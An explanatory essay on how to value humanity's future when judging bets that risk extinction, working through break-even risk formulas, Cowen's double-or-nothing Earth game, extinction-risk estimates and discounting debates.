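# Valuing the future in bets that could end it

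## The bet, the stake and the break-even risk

Some choices offer a large gain together with a chance of ending humanity or, in thought experiments, of ending everything. Philosophers and economists use them to test theories of choice under uncertainty. They are hard because the loss includes every year that would otherwise have followed, and people disagree widely about what those years are worth. The economist Tyler Cowen posed a much-quoted recent version in an interview recorded in January 2022, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). He asked his guest whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of producing a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

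At the time, Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and meant to give most of his money away. He had already agreed with Cowen that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total welfare they produce. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means valuing a gamble at its average result, however wide the spread of outcomes. He assumed that the two Earths in the game lay in universes that do not interact. If they shared a universe, humanity might have settled the second planet eventually anyway, and a duplicate Earth would not really double the value. Cowen told him to hold that constant. Bankman-Fried wondered how a player could know that the offer was genuine, then accepted the premise. He never plainly said he would play, but he did not object when Cowen assumed he would and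 asked about playing over and over. He said the result might be "an enormously valuable existence."

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and an appeals court has since upheld the conviction behind his 25-year sentence, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, told the court that he would accept a coin flip between destroying the world and making it at least twice as good. The sentencing judge called this thinking a "leitmotif" of his judgment of the case, as Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reported. Bankman-Fried's fraud doesn't settle whether the bet is a good one, because he could still be right about the arithmetic.

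### The rule for taking the bet

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $5. Expected utility theory applies the same average to utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the rule as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. This is the orthodox theory, but it has been challenged. The encyclopedia's companion entry on its rivals, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four sources of trouble: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. At least two of these, unbounded value and risk aversion, bear directly on Cowen's game.

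The rule ranks acts against each other, so judging a bet requires knowing what else the player could have done with the thing staked. Henderson, in *Opportunity Cost*, defines the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its next-highest-valued alternative use. If the best alternative to a movie is an evening with a book, then seeing the movie means giving up both the price of the ticket and the pleasure of reading. In Cowen's game the player stakes the future, and the alternative is to let that future happen. The opportunity cost of the bet, or the stake, V0, is therefore the expected value of the future without the bet. Because it is an expected value, V0 already includes the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause and the chance that it grows richer or settles other planets without the bet.

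Three more quantities complete the setup. The prize, V1, is the expected value of the whole future if the player bets and wins. It includes whatever part of the ordinary future survives the win, so it is the total and not the improvement. The risk of ruin, q, is the probability that the bet ends everything. Ruin itself counts as zero, since nothing good or bad happens afterward. (The past is the same whichever way the player chooses, and drops out.)

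Refusing the bet yields V0. Taking it yields V1 with probability 1 − q and zero with probability q, an expected value of (1 − q)V1. The player should take the bet if

(1 − q)V1 > V0.

Dividing both sides by V1 and rearranging gives q < 1 − V0/V1. The highest risk at which the bet is worth taking, the break-even risk, is therefore

q* = 1 − V0/V1.

The same condition has a second form that is sometimes easier to use. If G is the improvement a win brings, so that V1 = V0 + G, the bet is worth taking when (1 − q)G > qV0. In words, the chance of winning times the improvement must exceed the chance of ruin times the stake. When the improvement is small compared with the stake, q* is very nearly G/V0.

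For Cowen's game, suppose a second Earth exactly doubles the value of the future. Then V1 is 2V0 and the break-even risk is 50%. The actual risk is 49%, so a risk-neutral player would take the bet. Its expected value is 0.51 × 2V0, or 1.02V0, which is 2% more than the value of the future without the bet.

That thin margin makes Bankman-Fried's caveat more important than he suggested when he apologized for being "a party pooper". Suppose the second Earth does lie in our universe, and humanity had some chance of settling an equivalent planet without the bet and getting the same value from it. Each percentage point of that chance adds 1% of an Earth's value to the stake and nothing to the prize. A chance of just over 2% turns the bet from good to bad. The caveat is about opportunity cost, since a prize adds little if the player would probably have had it anyway.

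### Doubling what?

Ellison's and Cowen's versions of the offer sound alike but describe different prizes. Cowen's prize is a second planet, while Ellison's is a world at least twice as good. White, in *The FTX trial, day five*, words Ellison's prize as a world more than twice as good. The "more than" matters because, with a fair coin, an exact doubling only breaks even. Neither wording specifies how long the improvement lasts, and the answer depends almost entirely on that.

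Let one year of today's world be the value of everything good that happens in the world in a year at its present level, and suppose the future is worth 1,000 such years. If winning doubles all of it, V1 is 2,000 and the break-even risk is 50%. If winning doubles only the next year, V1 is 1,001 and the break-even risk is 1 − 1,000/1,001, or about 0.1%. Both wins make the world "twice as good" for at least a year, but a player who mistakes the second offer for the first will accept about 500 times too much risk.

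The example also shows that calling the stake in such a bet small is ambiguous. It could mean that V0 is small in absolute terms, for instance that the future without the bet is worth only a few decades of today's world, or that V0 is small relative to V1. The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of the two. It is 50% for a future worth 30 years and a prize worth 60, and also for a future worth 30 million years and a prize worth 60 million. A stake of a million years is small relative to a prize of a billion, so the break-even risk is 99.9%.

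Absolute size matters only through what it does to the ratio, and that depends on the prize. Most ways of making the future count for less apply to any future, including the one the player hopes to win. Take someone who decides, for whatever reason, that only the next 50 years count. Let the future again run for 1,000 years at today's level. The stake falls from 1,000 to 50, a cut of 95%. What happens to the acceptable risk depends on when the prize arrives:

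| What winning doubles | Break-even risk if all 1,000 years count | Break-even risk if only the next 50 count |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 50% | 50% |
| The next 50 years | 4.8% | 50% |
| Next year only | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Every year after the 50th | 48.7% | 0% |

Ignoring the later years makes no difference to a bet whose prize is spread evenly over time. It makes a bet with early benefits look about ten or twenty times more attractive, and it makes a bet with late benefits worthless, because the whole prize lies in the ignored years. Throughout the right-hand column, the stake is small in absolute terms but at least half the prize. So an argument that the future is worth little can justify gambling with it only if the argument reduces the stake by more than it reduces the prize.

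### The cosmic coinflip

The fullest popular defense of the bet is Joe Rogero's blog post *Flipping Out* (2024). Rogero imagines a godlike being, the Cosmic Flipper, who tosses a fair coin. Heads slightly more than doubles the expected utility in the world, and tails obliterates the universe. Critics of utilitarianism like this story because a maximizer of expected utility seems bound to keep accepting the bet until the universe is destroyed. Rogero thinks the story seems damning only because people badly underestimate the prize. The stake is the world, everyone in it and everything humanity might later achieve, and he thinks neither doubling the population nor making everyone twice as happy would come close to matching that. He suggests the prize would be more like a world where people stop aging, become much smarter and wiser, need food only for fun and hardly suffer. He writes that he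 would at least consider the bet for that prize. He adds that Bankman-Fried, whose attitude to risk he otherwise calls reckless and toxic, was right about this bet.

In ordinary speech, "utility" suggests happiness or usefulness, which a being with enough power could double. In decision theory the word has a narrower sense, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They laid down a few axioms of consistent choice, and the post *Why you must maximize expected utility* explains that a utility function describes the behavior of anyone who follows them. Bets determine the sizes of the numbers in that function. If ruin has a utility of 0 and the future as it stands has a utility of 1, we can offer a person a fair coin toss between ruin and some prize, and improve the prize until the person is indifferent between tossing the coin and leaving things alone. The toss then has an expected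 utility of 1, which is half the prize's utility, so the prize has a utility of exactly 2.

On this definition, it is trivially true that one should take an even bet on more than doubling utility, because "more than double" just means "good enough that one would take the bet." The real question is which states of the world, if any, are that good. Someone can refuse every prize at even odds without making a mistake in arithmetic, because for that person nothing has a utility above 2.

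When the prize is a doubling of the goods in the world, such as a second Earth, its value is open to dispute. Someone who adds up welfare will say that two Earths are worth twice as much as one. Someone who thinks value rises only with the square root of the quantity of goods will say 1.41 times as much, which lowers the break-even risk from 50% to 29%. One reader of Rogero's post argued that accepting Bankman-Fried's game requires value to be linear in matter and energy, so that twice the stuff is always worth twice as much. A person with such values must also prefer a 0.001% chance of colonizing the universe to the certainty of colonizing a thousand galaxies. (The two options would be equally good if the universe had a hundred million galaxies, and it has far more.) The reader also asked whether a duplicated mind counts at all. If a perfect copy of the Earth adds nothing of moral weight,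 V1 equals V0 and no risk is acceptable.

So Rogero was defending a different bet from the one Bankman-Fried had accepted. Another commenter made this criticism, saying that one can always improve a payoff until the game is worth playing, but that Bankman-Fried had said yes to plain double or nothing. The criticism seems right, but it doesn't count against Rogero's own bet, whose prize is defined in utility.

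Another commenter also criticized that bet, citing opportunity cost. The commenter wrote that a bet makes sense only when compared with what the player could otherwise have done with the stake, and that the universe has an absurdly high ongoing value on almost any method of valuation. By the commenter's rough estimate of growth, slightly more than doubling the universe's value fell astronomically short. The commenter thought the coinflip could make sense only if the opportunity cost of the universe approached zero, which would take three unlikely conditions at once, including a better-than-even risk of extinction.

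Rogero answered that the commenter had misread the offer. The Flipper was offering to double the universe's current expected value, including whatever the player thinks the future is worth, and add a little more. He agreed that merely doubling how nice things are at present would be nowhere near enough. The commenter acknowledged missing this and conceded that if the bet is good by definition, one should take it, even at 50/50. But the commenter still thought that the same fixed prize would not justify a second flip, and that the word "expected" was now doing "a bunch of hidden heavy lifting" in the payoff.

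The break-even formula shows that the commenter and Rogero were each right about a different bet. If the prize is a fixed improvement G, such as doubling the present year, the condition (1 − q)G > qV0 reduces at even odds to G > V0. The bet is then good only if the whole future is worth less than the single year that the Flipper doubles. That is close to an opportunity cost of zero, so the commenter's claim holds. If the prize is instead a multiple of the stake, V1 = kV0, as Rogero assumes, then q* = 1 − 1/k, which does not depend on V0. With k slightly above 2, the bet is good at even odds whether the future is worth a week or a trillion years. The opportunity cost is no smaller, but the Flipper has promised a prize that more than makes up for it.

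That promise protects Rogero's version from the objection, but it also makes the version hard to apply, as the commenter's second reservation suggests. Outside a thought experiment, people offer particular things, such as a cure for aging or a great deal of wealth, rather than "slightly more than double the expected value of the future." Someone then has to work out what multiple of the stake those things are worth. Rogero's own sample prize shows how large an error is possible. Suppose each year in his ageless and nearly painless world is worth three years of today's world, and the future lasts 1,000 years. If humanity would never reach that world without the bet, V0 is 1,000 and V1 is 3,000, so the break-even risk is 67%. If humanity would reach it unaided after a century, V0 is 100 ordinary years plus 900 at triple value, or 2,800. The prize is still worth 3,000, so the break-even risk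 is below 7%. The prize is the same in both cases, and the risks differ only because of the estimate of what would happen without the bet, which no description of the prize can supply.

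## Adding up a future that continues

So far the future has been worth 1,000 years of today's world simply by assumption. The most direct way to estimate the figure is to add up the value of every coming year, weighting each year by the chance that humanity lives to see it. On this method a distant year counts for less only because it may never arrive. (Counting it for less merely because it is distant is pure time preference, a separate and more contested step.)

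Let v be the value of one year of today's world, and let h be the background risk, the yearly probability of extinction from causes other than the bet. Suppose for now that neither changes. Humanity survives the first year with probability 1 − h, the first two with probability (1 − h)², and so on, so the stake is

V0 = v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + v(1 − h)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by 1 − h. A series of that kind has a finite sum, here v(1 − h)/h, and when h is small this is very nearly

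V0 = v/h.

In words, a yearly risk of one in n gives humanity an expected n more years, each worth v.

Now let the value of a year grow at a steady rate g. A year that lies t years ahead is worth v·e^(gt), and the chance of reaching it is about e^(−ht). Growth therefore cancels part of the risk, and the sum becomes

V0 = v/(h − g), provided that g is less than h.

If g equals h, every future year contributes the same amount, and if g is larger, later years contribute more. In both cases, the total grows without limit. The break-even formula then stops working, because V0/V1 is no longer a ratio of two finite numbers. A player who accepted the infinite total would refuse any finite improvement that carried any risk of ruin.

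### From one in six to years of today's world

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, cited the figure in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Ord's estimate includes disasters that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, and it covers only the coming century. If it referred to extinction alone and the same odds held in every later century, the yearly risk h would satisfy (1 − h)^100 = 5/6. This gives h = 0.182% and a stake of about 550 years of today's world.

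Other estimates are lower. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year. According to the blog post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the stake is 10,000 years.

| Background risk, if it lasts | Per year | Stake in years of today's world | Stake in life-years |
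|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes | 0.182% | 550 | 4.4 trillion |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 trillion |
| Ng's upper figure | 0.01% | 10,000 | 80 trillion |
| Ord, natural causes only | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 8,000 trillion |

The last column assumes 8 billion people. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán also counts each person's year as 0.85 of a year in full health, which cuts the first entry to 3.7 trillion and the third to 68 trillion. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2025), Ord gives a typical species lifespan as about a million years, which provides a rough check on the bottom row.

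At 80 years per life, 4.4 trillion life-years is 55 billion lives. That is a great deal to lose, about half the number of people who have ever lived, but it isn't astronomical.

For a small prize, such as doubling the value of next year and changing nothing else, the formula gives an improvement of v and a break-even risk of almost exactly h, one year's background risk. That risk is 0.18% on Ord's figure and 0.01% on Ng's.

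### Doublings until heat death

The commenter who criticized Rogero's coinflip assumed that total utility doubles every 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, and called this deliberately conservative. The universe reaches heat death, when no usable energy remains, in about 10^100 years, which leaves time for about 3 × 10^94 doublings. The commenter rounded up and concluded that a win would have to be worth something like 2^(10^95).

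The last year of the universe would be roughly that many times better than the present. Counting it at close to full weight means assuming that humanity will survive until then. A doubling every 300,000 years is growth of 0.00023% a year, and the risk of extinction reduces the expected value of later years faster than this growth raises it unless the background risk stays below about one in 430,000 a year for the whole 10^100 years. Ord's figure for natural causes alone would be below that limit, but his figure for all causes, if it lasted, is about 800 times too high. At that higher risk, v/(h − g) is 549.2 years instead of 548.5, so the commenter's growth adds about eight months to the stake. At a risk of 0.01% a year, it adds 2.4%.

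The estimate also depends on growth with no physical limit. After 266 doublings, or 80 million years, each year would be worth about 10^80 times as much as a year now, and 10^80 is a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of the commenter's doublings come after that. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long. He suggests that physical limits might instead allow growth with the cube of time, as a civilization spreads through space. Muñoz Morán argues that the limited amount of matter within reach is a good reason to cap growth at some level, however high.

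Even on the commenter's assumptions, the prize would have to be that large only if it were a one-off. If growth continued from the doubled level after a win, every later year would be doubled too, so V1 would be 2V0 however many doublings lay ahead.

Faster growth would make the sum diverge. At Ord's all-cause risk, 0.182% a year is enough. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) cites a projection of 2.1% a year for income per person this century. Thorstad, a philosopher, argues against extending such a rate indefinitely, since it would take average income above $10^100 within 110 centuries. He also points out that value need not grow as fast as income. Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad, but not necessarily a million times better off.

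### Lasting risk and the time of perils

Many people who worry about extinction believe both that the risk is high now and that the future at stake is astronomically valuable. *High risk, low reward* shows that these beliefs are in tension. Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's in which every century has the same value and the same risk r of extinction. The future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries like ours. That is four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

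Thorstad is mainly interested in the value of making humanity safer, but the same arithmetic applies to a bet. A 1% chance of ruin reduces the expected value of the future by 1%. That loss is equivalent to four years of today's world if the background risk is 20% per century, and about a thousand years if it is 0.1%. Someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway should therefore be more willing to accept such a bet.

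Growth does not remove the tension. Thorstad also lets the value of a century rise in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, to its square or to its cube. His formulas give the following stakes, in centuries like ours:

| Value of each century | Risk of 1 in 6 per century | Risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 99 |
| Linear growth | 30 | 9,900 |
| Quadratic growth | 330 | 2 million |
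| Cubic growth | 5,430 | 590 million |

The first entry is 5 rather than 5.5 because Thorstad counts a century only if humanity survives to the end of it. Cubic growth multiplies the stake by about a thousand when the risk is high and by about six million when it is low. The increase is smaller at high risk because civilization is less likely to survive long enough to benefit from the growth.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the point to published estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10^16 lives of a century each, and called this conservative. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Thorstad also reworked a study of biosecurity spending that had assumed ten billion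 people for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. At a background risk of 20% per century, the expected number is about 4 × 10^12, which raises one of the study's estimates of the cost per life-year saved from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000.

The usual reply is that the risk will fall. On this view, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is passing through a "time of perils": it has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to manage that power, and if it gets through, it will be fairly safe. Suppose the risk is h for the next N years and then drops to a much lower level l. The stake is

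V0 = v(1 − e^(−hN))/h + e^(−hN) · v/l.

The first term is the value of the dangerous period, and the second is the chance of surviving it times the value of the safe future that follows. Suppose the risk is Ord's one in six per century during the dangerous period and his figure for natural causes afterward. The stake is then about 830,000 years of today's world if the dangerous period lasts one century, and about 160,000 years if it lasts ten. If it lasts fifty, there is hardly any chance of reaching safety, and the stake is about 660 years, little more than if the danger never ended. So the reply works only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low.

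Muñoz Morán tested how much these assumptions matter by combining four paths for risk with five for value. The stake is finite in all twenty cases, but only because long-run risk never falls to zero and value doesn't grow exponentially forever. To compare the cases, he calculated how much it would be worth, in years of today's world, to cut a single year's risk by 0.01% of its level. With constant risk, the cut is worth 0.0001 years if value is constant and 0.067 if value grows cubically. With a time of perils, it is worth 0.0018 years and 10,900 years respectively. The worth of a small cut in this year's risk is proportional to the stake, so cubic growth raises the stake about 700-fold with constant risk and about six millionfold with a time of perils. Adding a second dangerous period later lowers the results by only about a quarter.

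Everything therefore turns on whether the risk will really fall, and *High risk, low reward* casts doubt on three reasons for expecting it to:

- Humanity may grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop of several orders of magnitude. Greater unity between nations, for example, might lead governments to care about everyone and not just their own citizens. But India and China each already hold over 15% of the world's population, so for them unity would multiply the importance of survival by less than seven.
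- Richer societies may buy more safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a growth model in which this eventually drives risk toward zero. Thorstad thinks it one of the best arguments available, but he objects that the model ties risk to consumption, while the dangers that most worry people come from technology. It also assumes that societies spend optimally on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.
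- Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes. By Ord's estimates, though, natural causes account for only one in 10,000 of risk per century, against one in six overall. Engineered pandemics and hostile AI could follow people to Mars.

These objections show that safety is not assured, but not that it is unlikely. Thorstad also set aside the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism* takes up that argument. The post distinguishes risks that recur every year, such as nuclear war, from risks that humanity runs once, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. Treating the second kind as if it recurred each year exaggerates the danger. The author puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5%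 or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgment and said that 0.5% seemed too low.

Even the lower of those probabilities makes the stake much larger. With a 5% chance of the case worth 830,000 years, in which one century of danger is followed by only natural risks, and a 95% chance of the case worth 550 years, the average is about 42,000 years.

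### Averaging over an uncertain risk

The same thing happens whenever the background risk is uncertain, even if it never changes. If h might take several values, the stake is the average of v/h over those values. Dividing v by the average risk gives a smaller answer, often much smaller.

Suppose someone is 99% confident that the risk is 0.182% a year and 1% confident that it is one in a billion. Using the average risk of 0.18% gives a stake of about 554 years. The correct calculation is the weighted average of the two stakes, 0.99 × 548.5 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,000, which is about ten million years, nearly all of it from the 1% possibility. With equal confidence in the Stern Review's 0.1% and Ng's 0.01%, the stake is 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of 0.018%, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

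The low estimate dominates because the high-risk possibilities contribute almost nothing after the first few thousand years. In the first example, the two hypotheses would be equally likely once humanity had survived for about 2,500 years. After 10,000 years, the risk would almost certainly have been low all along. A reader of Muñoz Morán's report similarly objected, in the discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, that if the risk per period is one in n, a model that holds it constant becomes wildly implausible far beyond n periods. Even a low but not tiny probability of low long-run risk can lead to huge expected values.

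This is the best answer to Thorstad's pessimism. The stake stays near 550 years only for someone who thinks lasting high risk is nearly certain, not just probable, and few people have grounds for that much confidence about the next million years.

However, the result depends heavily on what one believes about the low-risk case. A risk of one in a billion a year is a thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for natural causes alone, so it would probably require a civilization spread over many star systems. Assigning the 1% probability to a yearly risk of one in a million instead adds 10,000 expected years rather than ten million. But suppose that every yearly risk between zero and some maximum is equally likely. The chance of surviving t years then falls only in proportion to 1/t, and the expected number of years is infinite. Ord mentions survival chances of this form as a case in which the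 expected value is infinite even though the future is certain to end. The expected number of years is finite if humanity must be gone by some date. If that date is the end of Earth's habitable period, about a billion years away, the ten million years in the first example become 6.3 million.

The break-even risk for a one-off prize of doubling next year drops from 0.18% to about one in ten million, but it stays at 50% for a prize that doubles every year.

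### Prizes that fade and prizes that last

Most real prizes fall between one good year and an improvement to every year, and a framework of Ord's helps place them in that range. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, or average yearly value times duration. He then compares reducing extinction risk with several ways of changing the curve, and his comparisons convert directly into break-even risks.

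An "enhancement" makes every future year better by the same proportion. If winning makes every year 1% better, the break-even risk is about 1%, however long the future is. An "advancement" brings progress forward, so that humanity reaches each stage sooner. Moving everything forward by a year in effect replaces one year at today's level with one more year at the final level, and the gain does not increase with the length of the future. Ord calculates that for a species with a million years ahead of it, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of survival, assuming that value stays at a high plateau for most of that time. The break-even risk of ruin for a year's head start is therefore about one in a million. If the end of humanity also comes a year sooner, perhaps because the technology that causes it arrives earlier too, the advancement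 only removes a year, and no risk is worth taking for it.

Ord adds that many apparent enhancements are really advancements, because someone else would have made the discovery later or society would have reached the reform anyway.

The number of people in each future year matters as much as how well they live, and estimates of that number differ widely. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates an expected 10^30 future lives, or about 10^28 on very pessimistic assumptions about expansion. Most of these would be digital minds in a civilization that spreads to other stars and galaxies and lasts for millions or billions of years. Geruso and Spears (2023), two population researchers, object that projections in their field are nowhere near this high. Fertility is already below replacement in many countries, and if it stays below replacement worldwide, the population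 will shrink.

The growth formula also covers a shrinking population, with g below zero. If numbers fell by 1% a year forever and each life stayed as good as it is now, the stake would be about 85 years of today's world at Ord's all-cause risk and 99 years at a risk of 0.01% a year. Reducing the risk almost to zero would hardly raise the stake further. Population decline is therefore one of the few ways to get a small stake without a high risk of extinction. But the decline would have to continue for many centuries without anyone reversing it, and a modest chance of recovery would outweigh it in the average, just as a modest chance of safety outweighs high risk.

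Advocates of reducing extinction risk often assume that humanity would recover its numbers after any lesser disaster, so that only extinction changes the long-run total population. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023) checks this assumption against three standard models of fertility. It holds in the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population and survivors of a disaster have more children until they reach the old limit. It is unlikely to hold if social norms determine family size, because nothing then pushes numbers back up. It also fails in the Barro–Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, in which parents weigh children against consumption and higher wages make time spent on children more costly. With typical numbers in that model, any disaster short of extinction that killed more than about 13%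 of people reduced the long-run population by a larger proportion than it killed.

More generally, they argue that an event that changes people and capital together can have a lasting effect on population. If a nuclear war killed half the population and destroyed half the factories, wages and wealth per survivor would stay about the same, and so would family size. The population would therefore remain half what it would have been for as long as the model held. A bet that risked such a war would endanger half the stake even if it carried no risk of extinction, and q leaves out that loss.

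The argument also works in the other direction. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that saving a life with malaria nets and adding one person's share of capital would cost about $45,000 and make the population permanently larger. If 10^24 future lives are expected, each $100 would add about 2.75 × 10^11 lives, over 1,000 times a published estimate for biosecurity. They warn against taking the result literally because it depends on the Barro–Becker model holding indefinitely.

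The choice of model can change the acceptable risk of a bet a hundredfold. Suppose winning saves enough lives and adds enough capital to make the world's population 1% larger. If it stays 1% larger forever, the break-even risk is about 1%, whatever the stake. If the population returns to its old path after a century, the prize is worth about one year of today's world, and the break-even risk is 0.01% if the stake is 10,000 such years.

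## Discounting later years

Governments and companies usually count a dollar due in fifty years for much less than a dollar today. Discounting the future at stake in a bet the same way would make it worth much less. But there are three reasons to discount, and not all of them apply to a bet on humanity's survival. Later people may be richer, so that an extra dollar does them less good. They may never exist, because humanity may die out first. Or someone may hold that their welfare counts for less only because it comes later, which is called pure time preference. The formula V0 = v/h already accounts for extinction, leaving open whether to discount for either of the other two reasons.

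### Discounting money and discounting welfare

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, distinguished these reasons in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), a paper on how much of its income a nation should save. He pointed out that people may discount money at one rate and utility at another. Anyone who can borrow or lend at 4% should be equally pleased with £100 now and £104 in a year, however much they discount next year's happiness.

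The equation that economists now name after him sets the reasons side by side:

r = ρ + h + γg.

Here r is the rate at which a little extra consumption loses value with each year of delay, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The curvature, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar does less good as people get richer. If γ is 1, a dollar does half as much good to someone twice as rich, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much. Growth therefore reduces the good that an extra dollar does by γg a year. Economists usually merge ρ and h into a single term, δ, which can mislead. For example, the Stern Review set δ at 0.1%, all of it an allowance for extinction, with pure time preference at zero.

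*Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the debate, lists the inputs that different economists use. Stern's δ of 0.1%, curvature of 1 and growth of 1.3% give an r of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus used a δ of 1%, a curvature of 2 and growth of 2%, which give an r of 5%. In both cases, most of r comes from growth.

That part of the rate has no place in the value of a whole future. It measures how much good one more dollar would do for people who will exist anyway. If people in 2126 are four times as rich as people now, an extra dollar will do less for them, but their lives will be no less worth living, and probably more. Ruin would take away the lives. Greaves also notes that the equation holds only for marginal changes, ones small enough to leave the general path of the economy alone. To compare very different paths, one has to work out the value of each directly. Extinction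 is about as far from marginal as a change can be, so for the stake only ρ and h remain:

V0 = v/(ρ + h).

In his lecture on extinction, which the Australian Treasury published, Leigh said that discount rates of 3% to 5% make sense for income, but that discounting lives at 5% would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

### Bets that pay soon and bets that pay late

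If we ignore background risk for now and assume that every year is worth the same before discounting, the stake is v/ρ. The table gives the stake at four rates of pure time preference, and the break-even risk for four prizes.

| | 0.1% a year | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake, in years of today's world | 1,000 | 100 | 33 | 20 |
| Break-even risk if winning doubles every year | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
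| Next year only | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| The next 20 years only | 1.9% | 15% | 31% | 39% |
| Every year after the 100th | 47.5% | 27% | 4.7% | 0.7% |

Even at the highest of these rates, the stake is 20 years of today's world, which is 160 billion life-years, or two billion lives of 80 years each. A 1% risk of ruin would then be an expected loss of 20 million lives. Adding Ord's all-cause risk of 0.182% a year lowers the stake from 1,000 years to 355 at the lowest rate, but only from 20 to 19 at the highest, where impatience already accounts for most of the discounting.

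The break-even risk for a prize that doubles every year is 50% at any rate, because discounting reduces V0 and V1 in the same proportion. For the other prizes, what matters is how much of the stake lies in the years that winning would double. If those years hold a share s of the stake, V1 is (1 + s)V0, and

q* = s/(1 + s).

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the years after the 100th account for e^(−3), or about 5%, of the future's total value, so doubling their value justifies at most a 4.7% risk of ending the future. At 0.1%, they account for e^(−0.1), or 90%, and the acceptable risk rises to 47.5%. Lowering the rate has the opposite effect on the next 20 years, whose share falls from 45% to 2%. The acceptable risk for doubling their value falls from 31% to 1.9%.

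Impatience, like a refusal to count anything after 50 years, makes bets with early prizes more attractive and bets with late prizes less so. A player would run more risk for the earlier of these two prizes than for the later one if the discount rate is above about 1.4%, and less if it is below. In Cowen's game, a second Earth would be worth a 49% risk at every rate in the table if it were ready immediately, but at none of them if it took a century to become habitable. An impatient player also has more reason to bet at once than to wait for better odds.

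### Can expansion into space outrun discounting?

So far this report has treated a year in the distant future as worth no more than a year now. Later years might be worth more, before discounting, to a civilization that kept gaining room and resources by spreading through space. Phil Goetz's blog post *Rationalists don’t care about the future* argues that this growth cannot offset the discounting.

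Goetz imagines a civilization that starts at the center of a disc-shaped galaxy and expands at the speed of light. Value is proportional to the number of stars reached, which is roughly 120t² after t years. He bases his discount rate on investment returns, so value halves with every ten years of delay, or 6.9% a year. Because the number of stars grows only as a power of time, the exponential discount eventually outweighs that growth. Goetz calculates that about 97% of the discounted value would arrive in the first ten years. He concludes that even the certain extinction of a species confined to one planet would hardly matter to a rational agent who discounts.

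But "eventually" can mean a long time. A commenter, Dreaded_Anomaly, who had already found one error in the mathematics, redid this sum. At Goetz's own rate, about 97% of the value comes after the first ten years. (Goetz's version holds if future minds run 100 times faster than ours and discount by their own subjective time, which he also thought likely.) The corrected total is about 720,000 times what one star yields in a year. If each star supported as much value as today's Earth, the stake would be 720,000 years of today's world, compared with 14 years for a civilization that stayed on Earth and discounted at the same rate.

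In a thicker region of space, where a civilization can expand in every direction, the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. The discounted total is then proportional to

∫ t³e^(−ρt) dt = 6/ρ⁴,

taken from now to infinity. Each round of integration by parts lowers the power of t by one and brings out another factor of 1/ρ, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 over ρ⁴. The result is finite for any positive rate, but it need not be small. The fourth power makes it extremely sensitive, and reducing the rate from 3% to 0.1% multiplies it by 810,000. Discounting doesn't start to win until 3/ρ years have passed, when t³e^(−ρt) reaches its peak. That is a century from now at 3% and 3,000 years from now at 0.1%.

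Suppose expansion adds the equivalent of one present-day Earth after a century, eight after two centuries and a thousand after ten centuries. At a discount rate of 5%, this adds just under one year to a stake of 20 years. At 3% it adds about seven years to a stake of 33, at 1% it adds 600 to a stake of 100, and at 0.1% it adds six million to a stake of 1,000. So Goetz's conclusion is about right for someone who has a high discount rate and expects slow expansion, but badly wrong for someone with a low rate.

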